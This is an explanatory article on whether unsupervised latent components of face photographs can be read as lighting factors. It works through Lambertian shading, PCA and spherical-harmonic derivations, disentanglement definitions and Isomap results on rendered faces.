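# Reading unsupervised latent components as lighting factors, and how to test the reading

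## What a latent component is, and what would make it a lighting factor

In machine learning, a latent component is one number in a short description of an image. A program works out these descriptions from a large set of images, and a good description holds enough information to rebuild its image. Researchers then look at what each component seems to do and often name it after something in the scene. For photographs of faces under changing light, the usual names are illumination level (how much light reaches the visible surface) and light direction (where the lamp is relative to the face).

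In a typical case, Winant, Schreurs and Suykens (2021) applied kernel PCA to 1,720 face photographs in *Latent Space Exploration Using Generative Kernel PCA*. (Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the straight directions in which data vary most, and the kernel version can also follow curved ones.) They gave the method only pixels, with no labels such as the lamp's position. Afterwards they read the first component as the global level of illumination and the second as the position of the lamp. That reading may be right, but the components may also track something else that changed whenever the lamp did, and the pictures could look just as convincing.

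### Points, paths and rebuilt faces

A face photograph of 168 by 192 pixels has 32,256 brightness values. A trained model might represent one such photograph with two numbers, −1 and 0.5, and another with 1 and −0.5. Each pair gives a photograph's coordinates in a plane, and that plane is the latent space. Real models use more axes (Winant and colleagues kept twenty).

A decoder turns a point back into an image. It works even for points where no photograph lies, so it can produce face images that no camera took. In many models the decoder is a neural network. Winant and colleagues instead compute a weighted average of the 45 training photographs that best match the chosen point.

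A traversal changes one component and holds the others fixed. Decoding (−1, 0.5), (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5) gives a row of three faces, and if they brighten along the row, a viewer will want to call the first component brightness. An interpolation follows a path between two points. The straight path between the two photographs runs from (−1, 0.5) through (0, 0) to (1, −0.5). Both components change along it, so a viewer cannot attribute the changes in the pictures to either one alone.

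### How a lamp makes a pixel bright

To judge whether a component is a lighting factor, one needs to know what lighting does to an image. A physical factor is a property of the scene that someone can set and measure on its own, such as the strength of a lamp or its angle. For a matte surface, which physicists call Lambertian, a simple rule links these factors to the brightness of a pixel:

brightness = reflectance × lamp strength × max(0, n·l)

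Reflectance is the share of incoming light that the surface reflects. The arrows n and l both have length one; n points straight out of the surface, and l points from the surface towards the lamp. Their product n·l is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the lamp faces the surface head-on, 0 when the light only grazes the surface, and negative when the surface faces away from the lamp. The max(0, …) turns negative values into zero, and the resulting darkness is called an attached shadow.

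The first coordinate runs to the right of the picture, the second upwards and the third towards the camera. A point on the right cheek might have n = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and reflectance 0.5, and the lamp might have a strength of 200 in arbitrary units. With the lamp straight ahead, l = (0, 0, 1), so n·l = 0.8 and the brightness is 0.5 × 200 × 0.8 = 80. With the lamp 60 degrees to the right, l = (0.87, 0, 0.5), so n·l is 0.92 and the brightness is 92. With the lamp 60 degrees to the left, n·l is −0.12, so the pixel is black. The left cheek, with n = (−0.6, 0, 0.8), has the same brightness values with the left and right lamp positions swapped.

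| Lamp position (strength always 200) | Right cheek | Left cheek | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees to the left | 0 | 92 | 46 |
| Straight ahead | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 60 degrees to the right | 92 | 0 | 46 |

A frontal lamp of strength 230 would also give the right cheek a brightness of 92, so that pixel alone doesn't show whether the lamp is stronger or has moved. The left cheek does show the difference, because its brightness is 92 under the stronger frontal lamp and 0 under the lamp at the side. Lamp strength multiplies every pixel by the same factor, whereas light direction changes the pattern across the face. Direction also changes the mean brightness, which falls from 80 to 46 when the lamp moves to the side at the same strength. This causes much of the difficulty in reading components as "illumination".

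Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman (2001), in *From Few to Many*, write a whole image as x = max(Bs, 0). Each row of B is one pixel's reflectance times its surface normal, the direction the surface faces. The vector s points toward the lamp, and its length is the lamp's strength. A distant lamp is thus described by three numbers, one for strength and two for direction. The theory that faces under changing light need only a few components is also based on this compact description. Because direction takes two numbers, no single component can smoothly represent all of it. At best, a component represents one angle, such as azimuth (left to right), and leaves out elevation (down to up).

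Faces do not follow the rule exactly. A nose can block the lamp and darken a cheek that faces it. Such a cast shadow depends on the shape of the whole face, whereas an attached shadow depends only on the surface at that point. Georghiades and colleagues handled cast shadows by tracing a ray from each point towards the lamp and checking whether it hit another part of the face. Lee, Ho and Kriegman (2005) noted in *Acquiring Linear Subspaces for Face Recognition under Variable Lighting* that computer vision customarily treats faces as Lambertian anyway, and they judged that the bulges and hollows of a face are too slight to undermine the approach.

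When two lamps shine together, the image is also the sum of the images each lamp would give alone. With lamps on both sides in the example above, each cheek gets 92 + 0 = 92. This superposition holds for stored pixel values only if the camera responds linearly, so that twice the light gives twice the number. Many cameras brighten dark tones when they save a picture, and then the sum is only approximate.

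Lee and colleagues used superposition to simulate a face under up to twelve lamps at once, by averaging real photographs of it that were each taken under one lamp. The shadows softened with more lamps, and the results look like ordinary photographs. A decoder that only blends photographs can therefore produce a smooth, plausible series in which no lamp moves. For example, an equal average of the left-lit and right-lit faces gives both cheeks a value of 46, as two weak lamps on either side of the face would. If a single lamp moved from left to right, both cheeks would reach 80 as it passed the front, and the shadow of the nose would sweep across the face.

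### The Extended Yale Face Database B

Much of the evidence on lighting components comes from one collection of photographs. Georghiades and colleagues photographed ten people in nine poses, using a dome-shaped rig with 64 computer-controlled xenon strobes. The rig fired all 64 in sequence in about two seconds, which left the sitter little time to move or change expression. UC San Diego's *The Extended Yale Face Database B* adds 28 people under the same 64 lightings and nine poses, for 16,128 more images. It also includes cropped faces of 168 by 192 pixels, aligned by hand.

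Researchers mostly use the frontal pose of all 38 people. That should give 38 × 64 = 2,432 images, but the usual count is 2,414, as in *Bayesian Representation Learning with Oracle Constraints* (Karaletsos, Belongie and Rätsch, 2015). The 18 missing images are probably among those UC San Diego lists as corrupted during acquisition. Lamp azimuth runs from about −130 to +130 degrees and elevation from −40 to +90. At an azimuth beyond 90 degrees, the lamp is behind the plane of the face and most of the visible skin is in shadow.

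Winant and colleagues note that their design varied the lamp's position but not its strength, except in some pictures taken with no lamp on. The ground truth (the recorded settings of the scene) therefore consists of two angles per image, with no record of lamp strength to compare a component against. Each position also has its own strobe. If one strobe were slightly weaker than its neighbour, that difference would always coincide with a difference in position, and no analysis of the photographs could separate the two effects.

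Illumination level varies a lot in these images because the lamp moves and because faces differ in shape and skin. A component that tracks illumination level could therefore be real and still be unrelated to the lamp's strength.

### Uncorrelated, independent, disentangled

"Disentangled" and "uncorrelated" describe different properties of a latent space. Winant and colleagues write that components are easier to interpret if the space is "disentangled or uncorrelated", which seems to treat the two as nearly the same. Many discussions place a third property, statistical independence, between them.

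Two components are uncorrelated if no straight-line trend connects them, but they can still be dependent. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, gives an example with four equally likely points, (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The correlation is zero, yet anyone who learns that the first number is −1 knows that the second is 0. The same thing happens with lighting. In the table above, azimuths of −60, 0 and 60 degrees go with mean brightnesses of 46, 80 and 46. The azimuth determines the brightness, but their correlation is zero because the face darkens equally on both sides.

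Two components are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. This is generally a stronger property than being uncorrelated, though the two coincide when the components jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. PCA guarantees only uncorrelated components. Rotating Hyvärinen's four points by 45 degrees moves them to (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Every combination of signs now occurs equally often, so the two coordinates are independent. The correlation is zero both before and after the rotation, so it gives no reason to prefer either pair of axes. When the data vary more in some directions than in others, PCA chooses its axes by the amount of variation, which need not have anything to do with a lamp.

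Independent components can still mix lighting factors. Suppose that lamp strength a and azimuth b, suitably scaled, vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A model might store (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which are also independent of each other, though each depends on both the lamp's strength and its position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that such mixtures also exist for many other distributions.

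Disentanglement is a different kind of property because it relates the components to the scene, so nobody can establish it from the components alone. Early discussions of the idea already included lighting. In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent described an image as the joint product of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, and asked how a learner might separate objects from their shadows. Locatello and colleagues give the common intuition that a change in one factor should change one component. Other researchers require the reverse, that a change in one component correspond to a change in one factor.

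No definition of disentanglement is generally accepted. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, find that two influential proposals share largely the same requirements. Each component should capture at most one factor (modularity), each factor should be captured by a single component (compactness), and the components together should retain the image's information about the factors (explicitness).

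Compactness fits light direction badly. A model might well store azimuth as a position on a circle, with the sine of the angle in one component and the cosine in another, which few people would call a failure. The definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) allows a factor to occupy a group of components, with its axes placed in any way, as long as changes in other factors leave that group alone. The paper also points out that rotations in three dimensions do not split into separate parts, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. A lamp that can move anywhere on a dome around a face moves by such rotations. It is therefore natural to look for one group of components for the whole of light direction, and a model without separate azimuth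 and elevation components has not necessarily failed. From here on, "disentangled" has the broader meaning that each physical factor has its own component or group of components, and each of these responds to one factor.

Components can be correlated and still be disentangled. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of fruit. Shape and colour are different properties, but banana-shaped things are mostly yellow, so even a perfect shape component will carry some information about colour. They therefore require only that, once the true value of a component's own factor is known, the component gives no further information about the other factors. In symbols, I(Z; other factors | own factor) = 0, where Z is the component and I measures shared information.

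For the Yale photographs, this condition is a weak test of a direction component, because the lamp's position nearly determines the illumination level for a given face. It is a somewhat stronger test of a brightness component. Among images with equal illumination levels, a true brightness component should not differ between left-lit and right-lit faces.

Dependence between factors also makes learning harder in practice. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, generated images of simple objects in which size and viewing angle rose together. They trained 180 variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn a description and a decoder at the same time, on the most strongly correlated version. Even in the model with the best disentanglement score, two components each mixed size and angle. This happens because these models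 are built on the assumption that components vary independently. Under that assumption, a disentangled model would also generate large objects at angles where the data contain only small ones, and training penalises that. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under such an assumption, a model that matches correlated data perfectly must be entangled. Training on face photographs in which the light dims as the lamp moves aside similarly favours mixing brightness with lamp position.

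### Three common checks

Early work on disentanglement relied largely on visual inspection, as Almudévar and Ortega note, and most readings still start there. The simplest check is to pick a few regions of the latent space and look at the images from each. Winant and colleagues marked four regions on a plot of their first two components and found faces under visibly different light. This is good evidence that lighting, rather than the sitter's identity, shapes that part of the space. It cannot show what an individual axis means, because two regions can differ in several components at once.

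Traversing or interpolating between regions gives more detail. On one path Winant and colleagues saw the face grow lighter, and on another the light passed from one side to the other. A traversal can expose a bad reading, as when objects in the model of Träuble and colleagues visibly changed size and angle together. A clean-looking traversal is weaker evidence that a reading is right, partly because of the blending problem and also because a face grows lighter both when a lamp gains strength and when it moves round to the front. Shadows help distinguish these two cases, because moving the lamp shifts their outlines and strengthening it does not.

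The remaining check compares the components with the recorded lamp positions. One can colour each point in the latent space by lamp position, as Winant and colleagues did with the sign of the azimuth, or fit a regression that predicts the recorded angles from the components. Karaletsos and colleagues fitted such a regression using a variational autoencoder trained without labels on 2,114 of the Yale images. On 300 held-out images, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 20.4 degrees for azimuth and 10.5 degrees for elevation. If the lamps were spread evenly over their ranges, always guessing the middle would give errors of about 75 and 38 degrees, so the components clearly held a good deal of information about the lamp position.

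But the regression used the whole description, and it would have predicted the angles equally well if every component had carried a little of both. To support a reading of one component, the regression has to use that component alone, and the component must also be shown to stay the same when other factors change. Several numerical scores are now meant to measure this. None of these tests can be done for lamp strength on the Yale photographs, because nobody varied the strength and there are no recorded values to predict.

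## Principal components of faces under a moving lamp

Some of the earliest lighting components came from principal component analysis (PCA) of a single face, photographed repeatedly as a lamp moved around it. The sitter, pose and camera stay the same, so lighting is nearly all that varies. The physics is also simple enough to predict the components in advance, which limits what we can conclude from finding them.

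### How PCA works

PCA treats an image as a list of pixel values. It subtracts the mean image from every photograph, computes how strongly each pair of pixels varies together (their covariance), and collects these numbers in a covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components. Each one is a fixed pattern of pixel changes, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the photographs along that pattern. The component with the largest eigenvalue comes first, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying perpendicular to those before it. A photograph's position along a component, called its score, is the latent number that people try to interpret.

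The whole procedure can be run on the two cheeks from the earlier example. With the lamp on the left, ahead and on the right, the brightness values of the right and left cheeks are (0, 92), (80, 80) and (92, 0). The mean image is (57.3, 57.3). Each cheek has a variance of 1,668, and their covariance is −1,154 because one cheek tends to darken as the other brightens. The eigenvectors are (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2,821, and (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 514. The first component, the difference between the cheeks, captures 85 percent of the variance, and the second, their sum, captures the other 15 percent.

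The lamp had a strength of 200 in all three pictures. The scores on the two components are (−65, −16) with the lamp on the left, (0, 32) with it ahead and (65, −16) with it on the right. Moving the lamp sideways therefore changes both scores, which trace an arc, and neither component is the lamp's azimuth. Most people would name the components "side lighting" and "brightness", but the second score changes even though the lamp's strength does not.

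The order of the components depends on which photographs are in the set. Adding one picture with a frontal lamp of strength 400, which gives (160, 160), raises the brightness component's eigenvalue to 4,338 and lowers the side component's to 2,116. Brightness now comes first, with 67 percent of the variance.

### One face, many lamp positions

Hallinan (1994), in *A Low-Dimensional Representation of Human Faces for Arbitrary Lighting Conditions*, wanted a compact model that could generate a face under given lighting and estimate the lighting from a picture. The model assumed nothing about the shape of the face or how skin reflects light. Ramamoorthi (2002), in *Analytic PCA Construction for Theoretical Analysis of Lighting Variability*, describes how Hallinan and later researchers moved a distant point light over a sphere around a face or another object, kept the viewpoint fixed, and ran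 PCA on the images. In the face collection Hallinan built at Harvard, the sitters held their heads steady and the lamp positions were 15 degrees apart.

Hallinan labeled the five leading components of a face as frontal lighting, side lighting, lighting from above or below, extreme side lighting, and lighting from a corner. Epstein, Hallinan and Yuille (1995), in *5 Plus or Minus 2 Eigenimages Suffice*, then measured how much of the variance such components capture. For a face, three components captured 90 percent and five captured 94 percent. For a basketball, the figures were 94 and 98 percent.

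These numbers were surprising at the time because they showed that five components were nearly enough in practice. Each new lamp direction puts a different part of the surface in attached shadow, and in theory no finite set of components can reproduce every resulting image exactly.

However, the percentages are not evidence for the names. Five components span a five-dimensional space, and any other five perpendicular axes in that space capture the same 94 percent. Those axes would rebuild the photographs equally well even if each one mixed side lighting with lighting from above.

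### Predicting the components without photographs

Ramamoorthi derived the components from the physics. The derivation assumes a matte object with no hollows, so there are attached shadows but no cast shadows. It also assumes uniform reflectance and a distant lamp of fixed strength that is equally likely to be in any direction, including behind the object.

The main tool is a set of functions called spherical harmonics. A weighted sum of them can represent any reasonable pattern over a sphere, much as a sum of sine waves can represent a sound. The first few terms capture the broad features, and later ones add fine detail. The first harmonic is a constant. The next three are proportional to x, y and z, the coordinates of a direction (rightwards, upwards and towards the camera). The next five are quadratic, proportional to xy, yz, xz, x² − y² and 3z² − 1.

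The shading rule from the previous section contains the awkward term max(0, n·l), with n for the surface and l for the lamp. In spherical harmonics, written Yₖ, it becomes a plain sum:

max(0, n·l) = Σ Aₖ Yₖ(n) Yₖ(l)

The weight Aₖ is π for the constant harmonic, 2π/3 for the three linear ones and π/4 for the five quadratic ones. The remaining weights are zero or small, so the first nine terms give a simple approximation. With c = n·l, their sum is 3/32 + c/2 + 15c²/32. For the right cheek under a frontal lamp, where c = 0.8, the sum is 0.794. With the lamp 60 degrees to the left, c is −0.12 and the sum is 0.04, while the true value is zero.

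Basri and Jacobs, in *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces* (2001), and Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan, working separately, had already concluded that the images of a convex matte object under any distant lighting lie close to a nine-dimensional space. A matte surface blurs the light that falls on it, because each point adds up light from half of all directions. The nine terms hold over 99 percent of the energy of this blurring function. Ramamoorthi's later chapter, *Modeling Illumination Variation with Spherical Harmonics*, adds that the nine-term approximation is on average at least 98 percent accurate for any lighting. Without attached shadows, the three linear patterns alone would describe the images exactly.

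The experiments had found about five dimensions, though, so Ramamoorthi still had to explain the missing four. The explanation comes from carrying out PCA on the formula. The covariance of two pixels i and j is an average over all lamp directions. When these are spread evenly, products of different harmonics average to zero, leaving (apart from a constant factor)

C(i, j) = Σ Aₖ² Yₖ(nᵢ) Yₖ(nⱼ)

Subtracting the mean image removes the constant harmonic from this sum and leaves eight patterns. These would be the principal components if an image could show surfaces facing in every direction. But an image shows only the surfaces that face the camera, and on those surfaces some of the patterns look alike. For example, x and xz are both positive on the right of the object and negative on the left, and differ in sign only on the hidden side.

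Ramamoorthi measures this resemblance with a matrix of overlaps. The entry for two harmonics k and m is the sum over all pixels of Yₖ(n) Yₘ(n), so it depends only on the surface directions n in the image. Multiplying each entry by AₖAₘ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are the variances of the principal components.

On a sphere, one can check the side component by hand. In units of π², the entry for x with itself is 1/12, the entry for xz with itself is 5/256, and the off-diagonal entry for x with xz is 1/(12√5). This two-by-two block has eigenvalues of 0.1005 and 0.0024, so the two patterns combine into one component with nearly all of their variance and another with very little. The eigenvalues of all eight components add up to 0.4115, so the side component, which has the larger eigenvalue of the two, accounts for 24 percent of the total variance.

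For a face, Ramamoorthi took a three-dimensional scan of one person, computed the surface direction at every pixel of a frontal view and added up the overlaps. The table shows each component's share of the variance for the scanned face and for a sphere. The measured totals come from Epstein and colleagues, and the measured total for the sphere is from a basketball.

| Component, with Hallinan's name for a face | Face | Sphere |
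|---|---|---|
| 1, frontal | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 2, side | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 3, above or below | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 4, extreme side | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| 5, corner | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| First three, predicted (measured) | 91% (90%) | 91% (94%) |
| First five, predicted (measured) | 97% (94%) | 96% (98%) |

The agreement is close, and Ramamoorthi offers reasons for the gaps. Real skin is slightly glossy and real noses cast shadows, which would lower the measured figures for the face. For the basketball, Epstein and colleagues' lamps covered only the upper right part of the sphere of directions, so their images varied less than the theory assumes. Ramamoorthi also found that pictures of the predicted face components looked almost identical to Hallinan's. That comparison was by eye, but together with the variances it makes a strong case that the derivation is right.

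A "side lighting" component therefore follows from a shading rule, the shape of a face and an even spread of lamps, without any photographs. PCA of real photographs finds the same component because it is the direction in which such images vary most. If a model trained on faces under a moving lamp has this component, that is good evidence that the model has kept the lighting information. The component is no evidence that the model has discovered lamp strength and lamp position as separate causes, because a method that only ranks directions by variance would also find it.

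### What decides which component comes first

In *Low-Dimensional Representations of Shaded Surfaces under Varying Illumination*, Nillius and Eklundh (2003) extended the derivation to any mixture of lights and showed that two matrices determine the components completely. One contains the overlaps and so describes the object's shape, and the other describes how the lighting varies across the images.

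Nillius and Eklundh's results for a sphere depend strongly on the second matrix. With a single lamp of fixed strength, the leading component is the frontal pattern, which accounts for 43 percent of the variance. They then added ambient light, which arrives equally from all directions, and varied its level from image to image. The leading component became an overall brightening with some extra light at the centre, and it accounted for 63 percent of the variance. The side and vertical components each dropped from 24 percent to 15 percent.

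The choice of which mean to subtract has an equally large effect. Standard PCA subtracts the mean image of the whole collection. Nillius and Eklundh also tried subtracting each image's own average brightness, which makes the result insensitive to ambient light. For the same sphere and single lamp, the side and vertical components then came first with 39 percent each, and a centre-against-edge pattern came third with 13 percent.

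The first component can correspond to the illumination level in one analysis but not in another analysis of the same object with different preprocessing. Anyone who reports such a reading therefore needs to say how the lamps varied and what was subtracted. The lamp directions in the Yale photographs, for example, were not evenly distributed, so Ramamoorthi's shares of variance do not apply to them exactly.

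### Ties between components

On a sphere, the side and vertical components have exactly the same eigenvalue. A diagonal component at an angle t to the side component mixes side and vertical lighting, and its share of the variance is cos²t × 0.24 + sin²t × 0.24, which is 0.24 for every t. Horizontal and vertical axes are therefore no better a solution to PCA than a pair of diagonals or any other rotation of the pair. Which pair the software returns depends on small accidents such as noise or rounding. The researcher may then see "light from the upper right" as a component and think that this particular direction is meaningful.

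For a face, the side and vertical components no longer have equal shares. Human faces are longer than they are wide and curve more from side to side than from top to bottom, so moving a lamp sideways changes the image more than moving it up or down. The side component has a share of 0.33 and the vertical one 0.16. A diagonal component halfway between them would have 0.245, less than the side component's share, so PCA now separates side lighting from vertical lighting.

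The lamps were spread over all directions in the same way for both objects, so the separate side and vertical components on a face reflect the shape of the head. They would appear even if nobody described the lamp by an azimuth and an elevation. With a ball in place of the head, the two components would tie, and the side and vertical directions would no longer be singled out. Such ties also occur on surfaces that are not ideally matte. In a follow-up, *Phenomenological Eigenfunctions for Image Irradiance*, Nillius and Eklundh used measurements of real materials and natural light, rotated the lighting in every possible way around a sphere, and again found two leading components with equal shares, 0.37 each.

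Nearly equal eigenvalues cause milder trouble. Hallinan noticed that the components of faces fall into two groups, with frontal and side lighting in one and the other three in the second, and that components with similar eigenvalues may change places from face to face. The predicted shares mostly fit this. Frontal and side lighting are fairly close at 0.42 and 0.33, and so are the last two components at 0.035 and 0.021, but lighting from above or below should stay third. A component's rank is thus a poor guide to its meaning when its neighbour has a similar eigenvalue. Two components with close eigenvalues can also mix, because a modest change in the lamp positions can rotate their axes within the plane they span.

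### Patterns that no lamp can produce

Hallinan's names for the components suggest that each one shows the face under a particular lamp. Ramamoorthi objects that every component except the frontal one has negative values in some places and positive values in others, while light cannot be negative. Producing the side component directly would require a lamp on the right and a lamp of negative strength on the left. Ramamoorthi also argues that no single light source corresponds to the fourth and fifth components, which come mainly from the quadratic harmonics, and proposes labelling components by their harmonics instead.

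A component is better understood as a contrast added to the mean image in a positive or negative amount. In a traversal of the two-cheek example, moving 65 units from the mean (57.3, 57.3) along the side component gives (103, 11). This looks like a face lit from the right, but the real photograph with the lamp on the right is (92, 0), because its score on the brightness component is also lower. Moving 100 units gives (128, −13), which is not a possible image, although the pictures before that point would look sensible.

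In the harmonic expansion, the weight of the pattern Yₖ(n) in an image is AₖYₖ(l), so the weight of the x pattern is proportional to how far the lamp is to the right, and that of the z pattern to how far it is in front. For a lamp moving at eye level, these weights follow the sine and cosine of the azimuth, so the score on the side component mainly follows the sine and the score on the frontal component mainly follows the cosine. In these experiments, the frontal score therefore reflects the lamp's position, even though a face with a high score looks well lit.

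Lamp strength has no pattern of its own in this scheme. Doubling the strength doubles every weight, including that of the constant harmonic. In the latent space, this moves the image directly away from the point that represents a black picture, in a direction that depends on the lamp's position. A single PCA component could match lamp strength only in special cases, such as when the lamp changes in strength but never moves.

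### Faces of many people

In a collection with many sitters, the pictures also differ by identity, so lighting may no longer dominate the leading components. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1996) examined this through face recognition in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*. The eigenface method runs PCA on pictures of many people and identifies a new picture by finding the known picture with the closest component scores. Earlier researchers had suggested that the first three components mostly carry lighting, and that leaving them out would improve recognition.

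Belhumeur and colleagues tested the suggestion on Hallinan's pictures of five people. They compared components one to ten with components four to thirteen, so both versions used ten numbers per face. In one experiment, the training pictures had the lamp within 15 degrees of the camera's axis, and the test pictures included some with the lamp up to 45 degrees away. In another, the training pictures came from near-frontal and extreme lamp positions, and the test pictures came from positions in between. Dropping the first three components lowered the error rate under changing light. It also appeared to help on a second set of pictures, which Belhumeur and colleagues took of sixteen people at Yale, with variation in expression and glasses as well as lighting.

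This is indirect evidence about what the components contain. It shows that the leading three components separated pictures of the same person, and in the Harvard set those pictures differed mainly in lighting. The Yale result is harder to attribute to lighting, because a smile or a pair of glasses could have the same effect. For these tests Belhumeur and colleagues had also rescaled every image to the same mean and variance, which removes overall brightness and makes the result independent of lamp strength. That left mostly the pattern of light and shade across the face for the leading components to capture.

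Dropping three components did not solve the recognition problem. Belhumeur and colleagues thought the leading components were unlikely to correspond to lighting alone, and warned that discarding them may also discard information that identifies the person. PCA ranks directions by total variance, whatever its source, so a direction that varies with both lighting and identity can rank above one that varies only with lighting.

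Their alternative, called Fisherfaces, uses labels identifying the person in each training picture. It finds the directions that maximise the ratio of variation between people to variation among pictures of the same person. This ratio is low for directions in which one person's pictures differ widely because the lamp or the expression changed. On the Yale pictures, the error rate of Fisherfaces was less than half that of any other method tested, at 7.3 percent for tightly cropped faces and 0.6 percent when the outline of the head was visible. The identity labels let the method discount lighting without a record of the lamp's position, but they do not separate lighting from expression, since both count as variation within one person.

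## Isomap on rendered faces with one lighting angle

In the two-cheek example, PCA needed two components to represent one moving lamp, because the images lie along an arc and PCA only measures straight directions. Isomap, which Joshua Tenenbaum, Vin de Silva and John Langford introduced in 2000, flattens such arcs. Their best-known demonstration used 698 computer-rendered images of one face, each 64 by 64 pixels. The images varied in the head's left-right pose, its up-down pose and the azimuth of the light. The researchers knew these settings for every image, so they could compare a lighting component with the light's true azimuth.

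### From neighbours to coordinates

Isomap relies on the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images only when the images are similar. The first step links each image to its K nearest neighbours (K = 6 for the faces) or to every image within a fixed distance. The second step measures the distance between any two images along the shortest chain of links. The third step uses multidimensional scaling (MDS) to place the images in a space with few axes, so that straight-line distances match the chain distances as closely as possible.

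Five two-cheek images are enough to show all three steps. A lamp of strength 200 at azimuths of −60, −30, 0, 30 and 60 degrees gives the right and left cheeks brightness values of (0, 92), (39, 99), (80, 80), (99, 39) and (92, 0). Successive images are 39.6, 45.2, 45.2 and 39.6 apart, and all other pairs are at least 80 apart, so linking images less than 50 apart gives a simple chain. The first and last images are 130 apart in a straight line but 170 apart along the chain.

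MDS squares the chain distances, centres the resulting matrix so that its rows and columns average zero, and multiplies it by −½. The eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the new coordinates. Here only one eigenvalue is nonzero, so a single coordinate describes each image. Its values are −85, −45, 0, 45 and 85, rising steadily with the lamp's azimuth. The lamp moves 30 degrees each time, but the coordinate's steps are slightly uneven because it measures how much the image changes, not how far the lamp moves.

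### What the correlations leave open

To choose the number of axes for the faces, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford measured how much variation in the chain distances remained unexplained as they added axes. The unexplained variation levelled off at three axes, the true number of factors, whereas PCA and plain MDS overestimated that number. One axis correlated with left-right pose at 0.99, another with up-down pose at 0.90, and the third with lighting direction at 0.92.

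The correlation of 0.92 means that a linear relation with the light's azimuth leaves about 15 percent of the lighting axis's variance unexplained. Part of that may be harmless unevenness like that in the five-image example, and part may be error from the neighbour graph. It could also be pose, in which case tilting the head would move an image along the "lighting" axis even if the lamp stayed still. The three published correlations pair each axis only with its best-matching factor, so they don't test whether pose affects the lighting axis.

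A full table of axes against factors would. The published numbers fill only its diagonal, but they also limit the other six entries. Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020), in *Rehabilitating Isomap*, note that the axes from classical MDS are the principal axes of the embedded points, which makes them uncorrelated. The squared correlations of one factor with all three axes therefore cannot add up to more than 1. Left-right pose already has 0.98 with its own axis, so its correlation with the lighting axis is at most √0.02, or 0.14. If the factors were also uncorrelated across the 698 images, the squared correlations of each axis have the same ceiling, and the table becomes:

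| Axis, by its usual reading | Left-right pose | Up-down pose | Light azimuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right pose | 0.99 | at most 0.14 | at most 0.14 |
| Up-down pose | at most 0.14 | 0.90 | at most 0.39 |
| Light azimuth | at most 0.14 | at most 0.39 | 0.92 |

The lighting axis can't depend much on left-right pose, at least not linearly, but it could depend substantially on up-down pose. At the ceiling of 0.39, tilting the head by one standard deviation would shift a face along the lighting axis as much as moving the lamp by 0.42 standard deviations. Anyone with the recorded settings could replace the ceilings with measured values, and values near zero would make the lighting reading much stronger.

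Correlations would still miss a curved response, such as a lighting axis that rose equally whether the head turned left or right. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) avoid this problem in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* by plotting each learned axis as a colour over the plane of the two true factors. When an axis responds to only one factor, the colour bands run parallel to one side of the plot. For generated cat pictures that varied in pose and fur colour, a method related to Isomap produced such bands, but one neural network that compresses and rebuilds images did not.

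Other researchers have used the 698 faces to compare methods, mostly with looser checks. *LLE with low-dimensional neighborhood representation* (Goldberg and Ritov, 2008) studies locally linear embedding (LLE), which describes each image as a weighted mix of its neighbours and then looks for low-dimensional points with the same mixes. The standard version missed both pose and lighting, but the paper's modified version found left-right pose and lighting. *LDLE* (2021) introduces another flattening method and colours the embeddings by the recorded settings. Judged by eye, all but one of the methods compared "reasonably capture" pose and lighting. *A Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Framework Using Smooth Geodesics* (2017) scores embeddings of 400 of the faces, with and without added noise, by how well they preserve distances. Such a score can't support a reading of any one axis, because rotating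 the axes leaves every distance unchanged.

### Interpolations that look natural

Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford also argued that natural-looking interpolations confirm that Isomap has captured the structure of the data. They drew straight lines between distant points in the embedding and showed the images along each line.

However, Isomap has no decoder of its own, and the three images between each pair of endpoints were the existing images closest to the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along. They all look natural because the renderer made them. Using existing images rules out the problem that an average of photographs can imitate relighting, but it leaves only the order of the images as evidence. In a badly scrambled embedding, pose and light would change erratically along the line, so a smooth sequence is a fair sign that similar images lie close together and that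 the large-scale layout is sensible.

The images along straight lines in the embedding are not evidence about what its axes represent. If the embedding were rotated by 45 degrees, every axis would mix lighting with pose, but the same lines would still pass through the same images.

### Why the axes lined up with the factors

Donoho and Grimes point out in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space* that even when Isomap works perfectly, it recovers the factors only up to a rotation, a shift and a change of scale. The axes probably matched pose and lighting because of Isomap's final step, MDS, which orders its axes by variance just as PCA does. If the factors vary separately and fill a box with sides of different lengths, the longest side becomes the first axis, the next longest the second, and so on. If two sides are equally long, their axes tie in variance, as side and vertical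 lighting do on a sphere.

An earlier experiment shows how much the chosen ranges can help. In *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations*, Tenenbaum applied a first version of Isomap to 10,000 rendered views of a head. Azimuth ran from −90 to 90 degrees and elevation from −10 to 10, and the two axes correlated with these angles at 0.99 and 0.95 respectively. If a degree of either turn changed the image equally, azimuth would have 81 times the variance of elevation, so the two variances were unlikely to be nearly equal. A data set with equal ranges would have been a harder test.

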